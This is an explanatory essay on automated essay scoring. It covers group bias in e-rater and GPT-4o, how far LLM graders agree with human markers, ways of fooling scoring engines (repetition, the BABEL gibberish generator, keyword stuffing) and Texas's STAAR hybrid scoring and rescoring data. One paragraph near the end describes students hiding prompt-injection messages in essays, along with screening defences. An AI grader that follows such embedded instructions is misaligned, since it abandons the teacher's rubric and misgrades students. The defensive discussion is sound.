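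*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) made this kind of comparison for e-rater by gender, ethnicity and country. A later chapter with the same title (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2014) reports that human raters and e-rater gave most groups almost identical average scores on the GRE. The notable exception was test takers from mainland China, who got much higher scores from e-rater. The researchers found this especially puzzling because the difference did not appear in other Asian countries, or even in Taiwan. The pattern was broader on TOEFL, where the 2012 study found inflated e-rater scores for students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to The Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet.

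One possible explanation is that some students had memorized well-structured paragraphs. Human raters easily noticed that these were off topic, while e-rater rewarded the structure. The difference between mainland China and Taiwan on the GRE makes it unlikely that the students' first language was the whole cause.

Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, used GRE essays to investigate why the scores differed. They found that human raters seemed to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. A person might decide that an off-topic essay can't get more than a 2, however well organized it is, but in a weighted sum, good organization can make up for irrelevant content.

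ETS limited the harm on the GRE by having a person score every essay and using e-rater only to check that score, instead of averaging the two. It set a threshold for how far the scores could differ. Ramineni and Williamson report that this arrangement prevented an adverse effect on test takers' scores.

Comparing groups can't detect a bias that the engine and the human raters share. WestEd's *Machines Imitating Humans* points out that if the raters whose scores trained an engine were biased, close agreement with them doesn't make the engine's scores valid.

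Large language models have produced different errors. According to The Hechinger Report, ETS researchers Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang had GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, score 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. GPT-4o used the same six-point scoring guide as the human raters, but its average score was 2.8, compared with their 3.7. The gap was largest for Asian American students, who averaged 3.2 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from the human raters, a difference of 1.1 points. For white, Black and Hispanic students, the difference was about 0.9 points.

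The extra marks that Asian American students lost may reflect how rarely GPT-4o gives top scores, rather than a reaction to ethnicity. Human raters gave 732 essays the top score, and GPT-4o gave it to three. A grader that rarely gives high scores takes the most marks from the group with the best writers, which in this collection was Asian American students. If GPT-4o's score rose by only two thirds of a point for each extra point from the human raters, a group that started 0.6 points above the average would lose an extra 0.2 points, which is roughly what happened. Johnson and Zhang did not know the cause, but the students would have lost the marks whatever it was.

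Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, also tested GPT-4o, on about 5,200 essays from ASAP 2.0, a newer collection. They gave it a sample essay for each score and told it what share of essays had received that score. Its average score for each group of students was close to the human average. It gave Black students lower scores than Asian students, with an effect size of 0.71, but the human raters' scores showed a similar pattern. Burleigh and colleagues suggest comparing equally good essays from the two groups to find out whether the model adds a bias of its own.

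The model again bunched its scores in the middle, giving more 3s and 4s than the human raters did and no 6s. Burleigh and colleagues recognize that this makes similar group averages less reassuring. A program that gave every essay a 3 would show no difference between groups, but it would also give a strong writer from a group that usually scores low no credit for writing well.

Language models trained specifically to score essays can have group biases too. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, trained XLNet to score persuasive essays, then compared its scores by gender, ethnicity and whether students were still learning English. XLNet agreed strongly with human raters overall. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, summarize this study and another from 2025 as evidence that models can infer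 such characteristics from the text, and that the biases are greatest when they infer correctly. Removing students' names would not prevent these biases.

### Large language models as graders

The engines in the 2012 contest learned from thousands of scored papers. Teachers who use a general-purpose language model usually just give it an essay and some instructions, so the trained engines' good results don't necessarily apply to it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, collected 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. Agreement with human raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many of the values were below 0.70. In one study, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, the instructions and the essays. Li and colleagues did not calculate an average, because some studies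 reported only their best result and others reported a full range.

Agreement tended to be higher on public collections of essays, such as the one from the 2012 contest, than on smaller sets of classroom writing. This may be because the models were trained on the public essays and their scores. Burleigh and colleagues used unpublished essays to avoid this problem. Most of the studies Li and colleagues collected used GPT-4 or the older GPT-3.5, and only three focused on elementary school students.

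Corsi and colleagues tested newer models on ordinary coursework and exam answers. In March 2026 they had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities, which academic staff had marked out of 100. They tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the assignments, chose the most accurate version for each model, and tested it on the rest. They also combined the three models' marks. The best kappa for any model or combination was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan.

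Agreement between human markers is not a very high standard for a model to meet. Earlier studies of British university marking found correlations between two markers ranging from 0.47 to 0.93. The best single model's rank correlation with the human marks was within that range at Cambridge (0.67) but below it at Nottingham (0.46) and Manchester Metropolitan (0.43). Each assignment had only one final human mark, so the researchers could not measure how well two people would have agreed on the same work.

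When human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the marks from each of the three models typically differed by only 2.5 to 3. On average, the combined marks were almost 12 points too high for work that staff had marked below 50 and almost 12 points too low for first-class work (70 or above).

Some bunching is unavoidable when scores are compared with imperfect human marks. An unusually high mark is partly luck, so even a perfect marker would on average give that assignment a somewhat lower one. If two human markers correlate at 0.6, a 10-point difference between two assignments' marks corresponds to about 6 points of real difference in quality. Even at 0.47, the lowest correlation in the earlier studies, a perfect marker would preserve 4.7 of the 10 points, far more than the models did.

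When Corsi and colleagues rescaled Claude's marks to match the average and spread of the human marks, its kappa rose from 0.39 to 0.49, but its average error also rose, from 7.4 to 7.6 points. Adding 3.9 points to every mark instead reduced the average error to 6.7 points, with a kappa of 0.46. Rescaling restores the differences between good and bad work, but it also enlarges the model's mistakes.

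Checking one model's marks against another's helped little. The three models erred in the same direction on 63 percent of assignments, compared with the 19 percent expected if their errors were independent. They also agreed with one another most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers. The same mark from three chatbots is therefore not strong evidence that the mark is right.

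Better instructions didn't reliably help either. Li and colleagues had noticed that agreement tended to be higher in studies that gave models detailed scoring guides and examples. Corsi and colleagues gave no examples, and found that a university's full scoring guide improved none of the three models and made Gemini noticeably worse. Telling the models not to bunch their marks didn't improve any of them. Telling them how common each grade was helped Claude and Gemini, but not GPT.

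A university can't rely on another university's test of the same model. The models' average error was lower at Cambridge than at Manchester Metropolitan, and only about an eighth of the difference arose because more of Cambridge's marks were in the 60s, where the models were most accurate. On assignments with human marks in the 60s, the average error was 2.4 points at Cambridge and 5.4 at Manchester Metropolitan. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking.

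Corsi and colleagues also measured 33 surface features of each assignment, including its length, vocabulary, sentence structure and errors. The average of the three models' marks correlated significantly with 20 of them, and the human marks with only five. Averaging three marks removes some random variation, which by itself strengthens correlations, so this comparison probably overstates the difference between a person and a single model. The difference also varied by university. The models' average had the stronger correlation for 29 of the 33 features at Manchester Metropolitan and 27 at Cambridge, but only 14 at Nottingham.

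## Essays written to trick the scoring engine

Students presumably wrote most of the essays in these comparisons in good faith. Proxies work on such essays because good writers tend to write more, make fewer mistakes and know more words. A student who knows which features an engine counts can add those features without writing well. Page's side claimed that few students would try to fool a program in a real test, and that the program could flag odd essays. Researchers have since tested both claims, with mixed results.

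### Inviting people to fool e-rater

ETS began by asking people to trick its own engine, e-rater. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) recruited 27 writers, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's own specialists in writing assessment. They explained to the writers e-rater's general approach, its specific techniques and the cue words it looked for. They then asked each writer for two essays on each of two GRE prompts, one that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low. Two trained readers scored the essays from 1 to 6 without knowing the writers' intentions.

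The writers submitted 63 essays and made predictions about 54 of them. A later summary from ETS compares e-rater's scores with the average of the two readers' scores:

| E-rater's error | Essays meant to score too high | Essays meant to score too low |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points or more, as intended | 3 | 0 |
| 2 to less than 3 points, as intended | 5 | 3 |
| 1 to 1.5 points, as intended | 12 | 3 |
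| Half a point, as intended | 6 | 4 |
| None, or in the other direction | 4 | 14 |

The writers got too high a score on 26 of the 30 essays meant to score too high, but too low a score on only 10 of the 24 meant to score too low. Errors of half a point shouldn't count for much, because if one reader gives an essay a 3 and the other a 4, their average is 3.5, and any whole-number score misses it by at least half a point. Excluding half-point errors, the writers succeeded with 20 of 30 essays and 6 of 24.

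Even this may exaggerate their skill, because e-rater rarely gave very high or very low scores around that time. A deliberately terrible essay could therefore get too high a score without any trick. But that can hardly explain errors of three points. The largest errors came from essays that repeated the same paragraphs, sometimes lightly reworded. Other successful essays rambled or missed the point, but used the relevant vocabulary and complex sentences that e-rater scored highly.

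The essays weren't especially hard for people to score. The two readers came within a point of each other on 92 percent of them. E-rater came within a point of a reader on about 65 percent, compared with 93 percent in the same researchers' study of ordinary GRE essays.

These writers knew more about e-rater than most test takers would, although test preparation companies can read ETS's publications too. The 2001 report warned that e-rater might score essays inaccurately if used alone in a high-stakes test. ETS later added filters for problems such as repetition and having few words in common with the prompt. In a trial on GRE essays, the filters caught 96 percent of the essays that human raters had scored 0 on one task and 93 percent on the other. Only about 1 to 3 percent of essays needed an extra human score as a result.

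A filter can also flag good essays. ETS originally flagged essays of more than 800 words as too long for e-rater to score reliably. Most of the flagged essays had between 800 and 1,000 words, and of the essays in that range that were written for the task of criticizing an argument, 74 percent had received the top score. ETS raised the limit to 1,000 words.

### The BABEL generator

Defenders of automated scoring usually answered such experiments by saying that expert writers could fool the engines but students could not. *BABEL Generator* describes how Perelman tested this claim with a computer program, which was less intelligent than any student. He built the program, the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, in 2014 with three students from MIT and Harvard, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman.

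BABEL takes a few keywords and fills random sentence patterns with long, rare words. The resulting text is mostly grammatical but meaningless. One essay included the question, "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?"

Perelman reports that BABEL's essays consistently got high scores from several engines, including IntelliMetric. The most detailed results are for e-rater, which scored 38 essays on a GRE practice website. Of these, 16 received a 6, 18 received a 5 and four received a 4, for an average of 5.3. The four essays that received a 4 were the shortest, at 481 to 536 words, and every essay that received a 6 had at least 896 words. Because none of the essays had an argument, quality of argument can't explain why the longer ones tended to score higher.

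The features described earlier explain most of BABEL's high scores. BABEL doesn't misspell words, so it does well on mechanics. It uses plenty of transition phrases, which probably helped the discourse program find the expected parts of an essay. The keywords supply some topical vocabulary, and the long, rare words raise both general vocabulary features.

E-rater also adds up its features without checking whether each value is plausible. In the invented scoring model from earlier, vocabulary has a weight of only 7 percent. But if an essay's vocabulary is 5 standard deviations above average, it adds 0.07 × 5 = 0.35 to the total, or about three quarters of a point on the six-point scale. The essay gets this credit for vocabulary that a human reader would take as a sign that something was wrong.

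### The dispute over ETS's filter

For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018), ETS researchers generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 prompts from three high-stakes tests. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5, and its existing filters flagged none. A 2016 version, with new features for coherence and grammar, gave somewhat lower scores on three of the five writing tasks. The researchers acknowledge that the scores were still much too high.

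They then trained a classifier to tell BABEL essays from real ones with similar e-rater scores, using the same features that e-rater uses for scoring. The classifier made no mistakes on 41,260 essays that it hadn't seen in training. The task was probably easy, because the values for BABEL essays and real essays didn't overlap on one measure of vocabulary.

Avoiding false alarms on honest students' essays was a more demanding test for the filter. Cahill and colleagues ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams, and it flagged 90. (The paper's abstract gives 76, which is the count for only one of the five tasks.) Human raters had given 58 of the 90 a 0 or marked them as impossible to score. Another 31 had a score of 1, and one had a 2. The researchers defined any essay with a score above 0 as a good-faith essay. By that definition, there were 32 false alarms, or about one for every 13,600 essays.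 In a high-stakes exam, a false alarm would only mean that a person reads the essay, but on a practice website with no human raters, the student might get a 0.

One of the flagged essays printed in the paper reads as if someone had replaced ordinary words with rarer synonyms. The essay is about a reading passage and a lecture, but it has "perusing" where the writer evidently meant "reading", and the teacher later becomes "the educator". If someone did swap in synonyms, the filter had found a crude human version of the BABEL strategy. Judging by its score, the essay did not impress the human rater.

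Perelman objected that the filter catches text from a tool no test taker could use in an exam, and leaves the scoring itself unchanged. Cahill and colleagues had more or less conceded both points, writing that a student is unlikely to produce such text and that essays mixing some nonsense with reasonable prose may be harder to identify. Their classifier learned to recognize the output of one generator rather than nonsense in general.

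They did try a more general approach, which measures an essay's cohesion, or how closely its words are related in meaning. BABEL essays scored lower than real essays on this measure. On four of the five tasks, the most cohesive BABEL essays were only about as cohesive as the least cohesive real ones. On the fifth, where students summarize and compare two sources, the two groups overlapped considerably. A measure like this could improve the scoring itself, but in 2018 it was still a research project.

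ETS had the better case on whether BABEL threatened its exams. Perelman writes that e-rater supplies one of the two scores for each GRE essay, but according to ETS it only checks a human score. If the e-rater and human scores differ by more than half a point, a second person scores the essay, and the result is the average of the two human scores. A BABEL essay with a 6 from e-rater and a 1 from a human rater would go to another person, and the 6 would not count. This protection takes extra human work, since ETS expected that 41 to 47 percent of essays would still need more than one human score.

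E-rater gives fluent gibberish a 6, so Perelman was right that it doesn't measure whether an essay makes sense, even if its scores for honest essays agree well with human scores. But he also inferred that students could learn to raise their scores by adding pretentious words and meaningless sentences. BABEL's essays can't show this, because few students could write 900 words of rare vocabulary in half an hour without a spelling mistake.

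A simulation by ETS researchers suggests that a milder version of the strategy usually fails. In *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) replaced up to 5 percent of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. According to Cahill and colleagues, e-rater's score stayed the same for 80 to 90 percent of the essays. A program chose the words at random, so a careful student might do better, but would also have to memorize the substitutions and use them correctly.

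### What real students do

Real students are more likely to bring memorized text to a test than to invent nonsense. Measurement Incorporated, which sells automated scoring, argues that only a sophisticated writer could produce an essay with complex sentences but inaccurate content. The argument is reasonable for essays that students improvise, but a weak writer can memorize text that somebody else wrote.

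*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses* (2025) is about test takers who use such templates in high-stakes English tests, and reproduces one from Course Hero, a website where students share study materials. In *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024), Pearson, which runs another English test, describes how it added human judgment to its automated scoring. The paper includes a section on gaming.

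The best evidence that memorized text can raise an engine's scores comes from GRE test takers in mainland China, whose essays e-rater scored higher on average than human raters did. The average gap was 0.45 points on the task that asks for an opinion on a general issue, and smaller on the task that asks students to criticize a particular argument. ETS's explanation is that coaching schools have students memorize generic passages. It takes the difference between the tasks as support, since such passages are harder to fit into a response to a specific argument. In a later sample, test takers from mainland China wrote longer essays than the average test taker and got higher scores for organization, despite making more language errors.

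This evidence is indirect, because nobody observed the students memorizing anything. ETS still began following each prompt with a more specific question, partly to discourage memorized responses. It also developed software that finds passages very similar to those in other test takers' essays.

A direct search for memorized language found less reason for concern. In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) studied "shell language", general-purpose phrases that can frame an argument on almost any topic. They tested a detection program on more than 200,000 GRE essays, then used it to choose essays for experts to rescore. They found no sign that shell language had raised the original scores. Because human raters determined GRE scores, this is reassuring about the exam, but it doesn't show how e-rater alone would have treated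 the same language.

Short answers may be easier to game than essays, because engines that score them often look for particular content. In *Managing What We Can Measure*, Higgins and Heilman (2014) altered short answers in ways that a student might try, such as adding words from the question or general academic vocabulary. They tested three open-source engines that had done well in a later Hewlett contest for short answers. According to a summary by Cahill and colleagues, some simple strategies had a large effect, but some engines were much more susceptible than others, and the researchers could not predict which from the engines' design. These were also simulations, so they don't show how many students would try such strategies.

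At least one student has clearly tricked a scoring engine on real schoolwork. In 2020 Dana Simmons, a history professor at the University of California, found her 12-year-old son in tears because Edgenuity, an online learning platform, had given him 50 out of 100 on his first short-answer homework. Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* recounts that Simmons looked at the correct answers Edgenuity showed afterwards and worked out that the software was probably scoring answers by keywords. Her son began adding a jumble of likely keywords to his answers. According to The Independent, Simmons said on Twitter that he went from an F to an A+ "without learning a thing".

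Privacy International's *Students game grading algorithm for perfect scores*, which summarizes an article in The Verge, reports that students at other schools also used this strategy and similar ones. More than 20,000 schools used the platform, but there is no count of how many students gamed it. The case undermines the idea that only experts can work out what a program rewards, but it doesn't show that essay engines are as easy to fool as a keyword checker. The Simmons family could make repeated attempts, see scores immediately and compare their answers with the correct ones, whereas an exam gives a student one attempt and, on the GRE, a human reader.

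Gaming by real students is also harder to detect than BABEL essays. Zhang, Pang and colleagues built a detector for gaming in students' written answers to open-ended questions in learning software. Given one gamed answer and one honest answer, it would rate the gamed one as more suspicious about 82 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to help find students who need attention, but not to accuse anyone of cheating.

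### Neural engines and language models

The patterns that neural engines learn can be as easy to exploit as e-rater's proxies. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Ravindran and Choi in which repeating a whole response at its end raised a neural engine's score by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Repetition was also one of the most successful tricks against e-rater in 2001.

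General-purpose language models don't learn to favor longer essays from a set of scored examples, and they often reward length less than people do. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 models with downloadable weights score 1,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. Essay length had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human scores and 0.42 with the typical model's scores. On average, the typical model scored the shortest fifth of the essays half a point above the human scores and the longest fifth 0.8 points below them.

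This isn't true of every kind of essay. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) also found that a model was less sensitive to length than human raters were on essays from this collection, but there was practically no difference on a second collection. On a third, the model's scores correlated more strongly with length than the human scores did (0.33 versus 0.18).

A grader that gives less weight to length should be harder to fool with padding, but it may also agree less with human raters. None of the 18 models in Rangel and Davalos reached the customary pass mark of 0.70 for quadratic weighted kappa, and the best reached 0.60. The researchers then used 100 human-scored essays to find the best way to convert length into a score. Scores based on length alone reached 0.69 on the remaining essays. Combining length with the average score from the three best models raised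 the kappa to 0.76, about the same as the kappa between two human raters.

The combination brings back an old weakness. In one version that the researchers print, the score depends on the models' average, $m$, and the number of words, $L$:

$$s = -6.91 + 0.57\,m + 1.39 \ln L$$

Suppose all three models give a 350-word essay a 3. The formula produces 2.94, which that version's cut-offs convert to a 3. If the student pads the essay to 700 words and the models still give it a 3, the formula produces 3.91, which converts to a 4. If students know that length counts, agreement with human raters on good-faith essays is therefore a poor guide to which system a school should use.

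Testing whether padding changes the score a model gives takes experiments, since correlations only describe the essays that students happened to write. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 short answers from a test of skills such as collaboration, in which students explain how they would handle a difficult situation. The scoring system uses GPT-5 models to look for relevant features in each answer and a regression to convert these features into a score from 1 to 5.

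| Change to the answers | Average length in words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 107 | 2.82 |
| Description of the situation added | 96 | 3.12 |
| Stock phrase added | 66 | 3.28 |
| Matched with another question about the same skill | 54 | 2.38 |
| Matched with a question about a different skill | 54 | 1.69 |

Padding didn't help, and repetition lowered the score. The stock phrase helped slightly, perhaps because it expressed an attitude that earned points on the test. The system penalized off-topic answers, but less so if they showed the right skill in the wrong situation. Those answers kept about two thirds of their points above the minimum score. This result makes me more concerned about memorized answers than about padding.

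 A student with a memorized answer about collaboration could use it for several questions and still get a middling score.

Writing style had little effect on scores. When Walsh and Ivan had a language model rewrite the answers in very simple English, the average score fell from 3.11 to 2.89, and more complex wording raised it to 3.22. Random spelling errors hardly mattered until they affected about a third of the characters. But the test wasn't meant to measure writing quality, and the researchers had designed the system to ignore it. Essay grading is harder because the system has to reward good writing without rewarding mere fluency. Both researchers work for the company that administers the test, and they studied only one scoring system.

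Language models can be tricked in a way that e-rater could not, because they follow written instructions and an essay can contain them. In a "prompt injection", a student hides a message to the grader in the essay, and the model may follow it instead of the teacher's scoring guide. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) discusses this risk for national exams. It suggests screening essays for such messages and telling the model to treat everything in the essay as text to grade, not as instructions.

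## Machine scoring and human review in the Texas state exams

Texas relies on its scoring engine much more heavily than the GRE, where a person scores every essay and e-rater only checks that score. Since December 2023, the state has used hybrid scoring for written answers in its school exams, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). An engine scores every answer, and people also score about a quarter of them. When an answer has a human score, that score counts. Otherwise, the engine's score stands unless someone rescores the answer later.

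Texas had redesigned the exams to include six to seven times as many open-ended questions. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary raters in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, with the automated scoring engine in use.

### How an answer gets its score

The most detailed account of the system is the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a study by Cambium Assessment, the company whose scoring engine the state uses. It covers the reading and writing exams, in which students in each grade from 3 to 8, and in the high school courses English I and English II, wrote two short answers and an essay. A human rater can give an essay up to 3 points for ideas and 2 for conventions, such as grammar and spelling. The state adds the scores of two raters, so the maximum is 10.

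The engine imitates this arrangement with two models, one trained to predict the first rater's score and the other the second rater's. Each model produces a probability for every possible score, and the engine picks the most likely total. For example, the first model might give an essay a 10 percent chance of a 0 for conventions, a 60 percent chance of a 1 and a 30 percent chance of a 2, while the second model gives 10, 50 and 40 percent. A 1 is the most likely score in both models, but the most likely total is 3, with a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 39 percent. A total of 2 has a probability of 37 percent, so the essay gets a 3.

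Cambium first trained the engine on answers to the same questions in earlier trials. A few days after the spring 2024 exams ended, it retrained the engine on answers from those exams that people had already scored, and the new version rescored everything. Unlike generative AI, the engine can only produce scores. This difference matters more than the one state officials stress, which is that the engine does not learn from one answer to the next. The model behind a chatbot doesn't normally do that either.

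An answer can go to a person for three reasons. About a tenth go at random, as a check on the engine. Others go because something about them is unusual, such as many words that the engine did not meet in training, or a big difference between the two models' scores. The third reason is low confidence. A separate statistical model estimates how likely the engine's score is to match a human score, and people score the answers in the lowest tenth. Because both versions of the engine flagged answers, the total came to more than a tenth:

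| Reason for human scoring, spring 2024 | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Unusual answer or score | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% |
| All reasons | 27.8% | 29.2% |

The engine determined the final score for 71.8 percent of the 9.69 million answers, and people determined it for the other 28.2 percent. The raters did not see the engine's scores, so the random check was a fair test. On the essays in that check, the engine's agreement with the human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, well above the customary minimum. Still, the engine's total for ideas or for conventions differed from the human total by at least two points on 7 to 13 percent of essays, depending on the grade.

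The confidence rule seems to pick the right answers for human review. Most kappas for low-confidence essays fell below 0.70. Low-confidence answers were also harder for people to score. Two raters gave the same score to 79 percent of the low-confidence short answers, compared with 85 percent of those in the random check.

### Zeros that nobody checks

The engine gives a zero, without human review, to any answer that is blank, amounts to "I don't know", consists mostly of repeated text, or is longer than 30 characters and mostly in Spanish. (Texas also offers the exams in Spanish, and people score all of those answers.) It does the same for an essay that has fewer than nine words, or if at least 80 percent of the essay matches the reading passage, the question or the directions.

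Under these rules, about 10 percent of all essays in spring 2024, or some 320,000, got an automatic zero. The random check apparently skipped these essays too. In third grade, 15.7 percent of essays got an automatic zero, and the random check covered 8.5 percent of all essays, almost exactly a tenth of those without an automatic zero.

Most of these zeros are probably right, since eight words are too few for an essay. The rule on copying, which gave about 126,000 essays a zero, is more doubtful. Human raters use a similar code only for answers with no original writing. A 300-word essay with 240 copied words still has 60 of the student's own, and a person might find something in them worth a point. Having people score a random tenth of all the automatic zeros on essays would show how often the rules are wrong, and would add only about 1 percent to the number of answers people already score.

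The Texas Education Agency had described the system differently. According to its *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), answers that the engine flags with such codes go to trained human raters. The agency repeated this in a March 2024 letter to school districts, *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), and explicitly included very short, repetitive and copied answers. Either the rules changed before the spring exams or the description was wrong.

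The letter responded to educators' questions about the first exams the engine scored, in December 2023. *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that critics objected to a spike in zeros on the writing questions. The Texas Education Agency blamed the spike on other causes, including the large number of students retaking the exam. In a presentation, the agency also pointed out that the earlier redesign had changed the essays and their scoring guides, which affected scores separately from the engine.

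Both explanations are plausible. Students who retake an exam are weaker writers on average, and the new scoring guide is strict. An essay with a controlling idea can still get a 0 for ideas if it has no introduction or conclusion and little development. A 0 for ideas automatically means a 0 for conventions. But the agency gave districts little chance to check. It offered to let them see essays that had scored zero, but would not discuss the scoring or rescore requests at the viewings. It said it might reuse the questions and had to keep them secure.

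The spring 2024 study is a better test of whether the engine gives too many zeros. The first two columns below compare scores for ideas on the randomly checked essays without special codes. The last column shows the share of all essays that got an automatic zero.

| Grade or course | Zero from human raters | Zero from engine | Automatic zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 26% | 15.7% |
| 4 | 24% | 18% | 11.3% |
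| 5 | 47% | 38% | 7.3% |
| 6 | 33% | 27% | 8.3% |
| 7 | 21% | 20% | 7.2% |
| 8 | 22% | 19% | 8.7% |
| English I | 32% | 28% | 12.4% |
| English II | 23% | 21% | 9.1% |

In every grade, the engine gave fewer zeros than people did. This supports the agency only indirectly, because the December exams had different questions and students. It also doesn't show whether people would have agreed with the engine's zeros.

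### What the rescoring figures can show

School districts have become much more willing to challenge scores. Menchaca gives the state's figures for requests to rescore written answers on the reading exams: 2,758 in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. People do all the rescoring. In 2026 they raised more than 13,300 scores. The engine had originally given 58 percent of those scores, and human raters had given 42 percent.

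About one request in five therefore succeeded. Schools choose which answers to send, presumably those that look underscored, so this rate can't be applied to all scores. It also depends on how selective schools are. Menchaca reports twice as many corrections as in 2025, which implies about 6,650 corrections that year and a success rate of about 31 percent. The rate fell to 21 percent as requests tripled. But the 43,000 additional requests produced about 6,650 additional corrections, or one for every six or seven requests, so schools still had scores worth challenging.

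A higher score on review doesn't prove that the first score was wrong either. In spring 2024, two human raters gave the same score for ideas to only 60 to 69 percent of the essays in the random check. If a school sends in an essay that one reader would give a 1 and another a 2, a new reader may well raise the score even though the first one was defensible.

It is tempting to read the 58 percent as evidence that the engine makes more mistakes than people do. But the engine also gives most of the scores. If schools had challenged answers in proportion to the engine's share of all final scores in 2024, about 72 percent of the requests would have involved machine scores. The engine would then account for fewer corrections than expected. The conclusion depends entirely on what schools sent in:

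| Machine-scored share of requests (assumed) | Machine scores raised | Human scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 17% | 31% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 50% | 24% | 17% |

The system deliberately gives people the hardest answers, so even the first row doesn't show that they score less accurately. In spring 2024, almost six in ten of the answers that people scored went to them because the machine's confidence was low, and raters disagree more often about such answers whoever scored them first.

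The most useful missing figures are the numbers of review requests for machine-scored and for human-scored answers, which would give the success rate for each. The state would also have to separate the answers sent to human scorers at random from those sent because the engine had trouble with them, and count any scores that reviewers thought were too high.

The random check in spring 2024 would allow a better comparison than appeals do, because it gave about 927,000 answers both a human score and an independent engine score. If experts rescored a few thousand of these without seeing either score, the state could compare how people and the engine erred on the same answers, whether the scores were too high or too low. The comparison would not be affected by which answers schools chose to appeal, or by differences in difficulty between the answers scored by people and those scored by the engine.

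### The cost of scoring and the cost of appealing

The agency's main argument for the engine is that it saves money and time. Its spokesperson, Jake Kobersky, told Menchaca that scoring every essay by hand would require four to five times as many human raters, cost another $15 million to $20million a year and delay the results. The estimate of raters is believable, since people now score only a little over a quarter of the answers. More than 3.2 million students took the reading exams in spring 2026, so the extra cost would be about $5 to $6 per student, even if reading accounted for all of it.

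Texas could probably afford human scoring, and people did score the redesigned exams in spring 2023. But the expense might lead a state to ask fewer written questions. An agency official told The Texas Tribune that the state wanted to keep as many open-ended questions as it could, but that they took "an incredible amount of time to score". If the alternative to the scoring engine is more multiple-choice questions, the case for using the engine is much stronger than it would be on savings alone. Human scoring wouldn't end the appeals, since people had given about 5,600 of the scores that reviewers raised in 2026.

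The districts argue that wrong scores have serious consequences. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarizes Menchaca's reporting, quotes Allison Matney of the Texas Center for School Accountability as saying that a couple of points could decide whether a student graduates or has to do remedial work. The exams also affect the A to F ratings of schools and districts, and years of failing ratings can lead the state to replace an elected school board.

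Dallas submitted more than 5,100 reading tests for rescoring, and 34 percent received higher scores. The district estimated that requested and automatic rescores together raised the ratings of five schools, one from a D to a C and four from a C to a B. Rachel White, an education researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, saw the rise in requests as a sign that teachers who read their students' essays increasingly disagree with the scores, whether a machine or a person gave them.

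The districts' figures also show that more than 250 districts and charter networks asked for rescores, and that nearly 90 percent of them had at least one score go up. This is less impressive than it sounds, because at a success rate of one in five, a district that sent only ten tests would have about a 90 percent chance of at least one increase.

The agency's own figure, that less than 0.5 percent of written answers had their scores changed, is also misleading. It is low mostly because schools requested rescores for only about 2 percent of the tests, assuming one request per test. If one in 50 of the other tests also had a score that a reviewer would raise, that would be about 63,000 tests, more than four times the number of corrections.

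Requesting a rescore costs $50 per test if the score stays the same and nothing if it changes. At the statewide success rate, a district pays about $190 in fees for each score it gets raised. Dallas, where a third of the requests succeeded, paid about $100. The fees are small compared with the value of a better school rating, but a district also needs staff to read the answers, know the scoring guide and choose the tests most likely to gain points. Larger districts probably find this easier. Parents can't submit a request themselves, so a student with a wrong score depends on the district to act.

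A district also has little reason to challenge a score if the correction wouldn't change anything it cares about. North East, a district that submitted no requests, said it had reviewed its students' scores and decided that rescoring would not improve them or its schools' ratings. The state rescores essays automatically, at no charge, when a student is one point below the next performance level. This protects some students whose districts don't appeal, but it doesn't help a student who is several points below the next level because of a badly misjudged essay.

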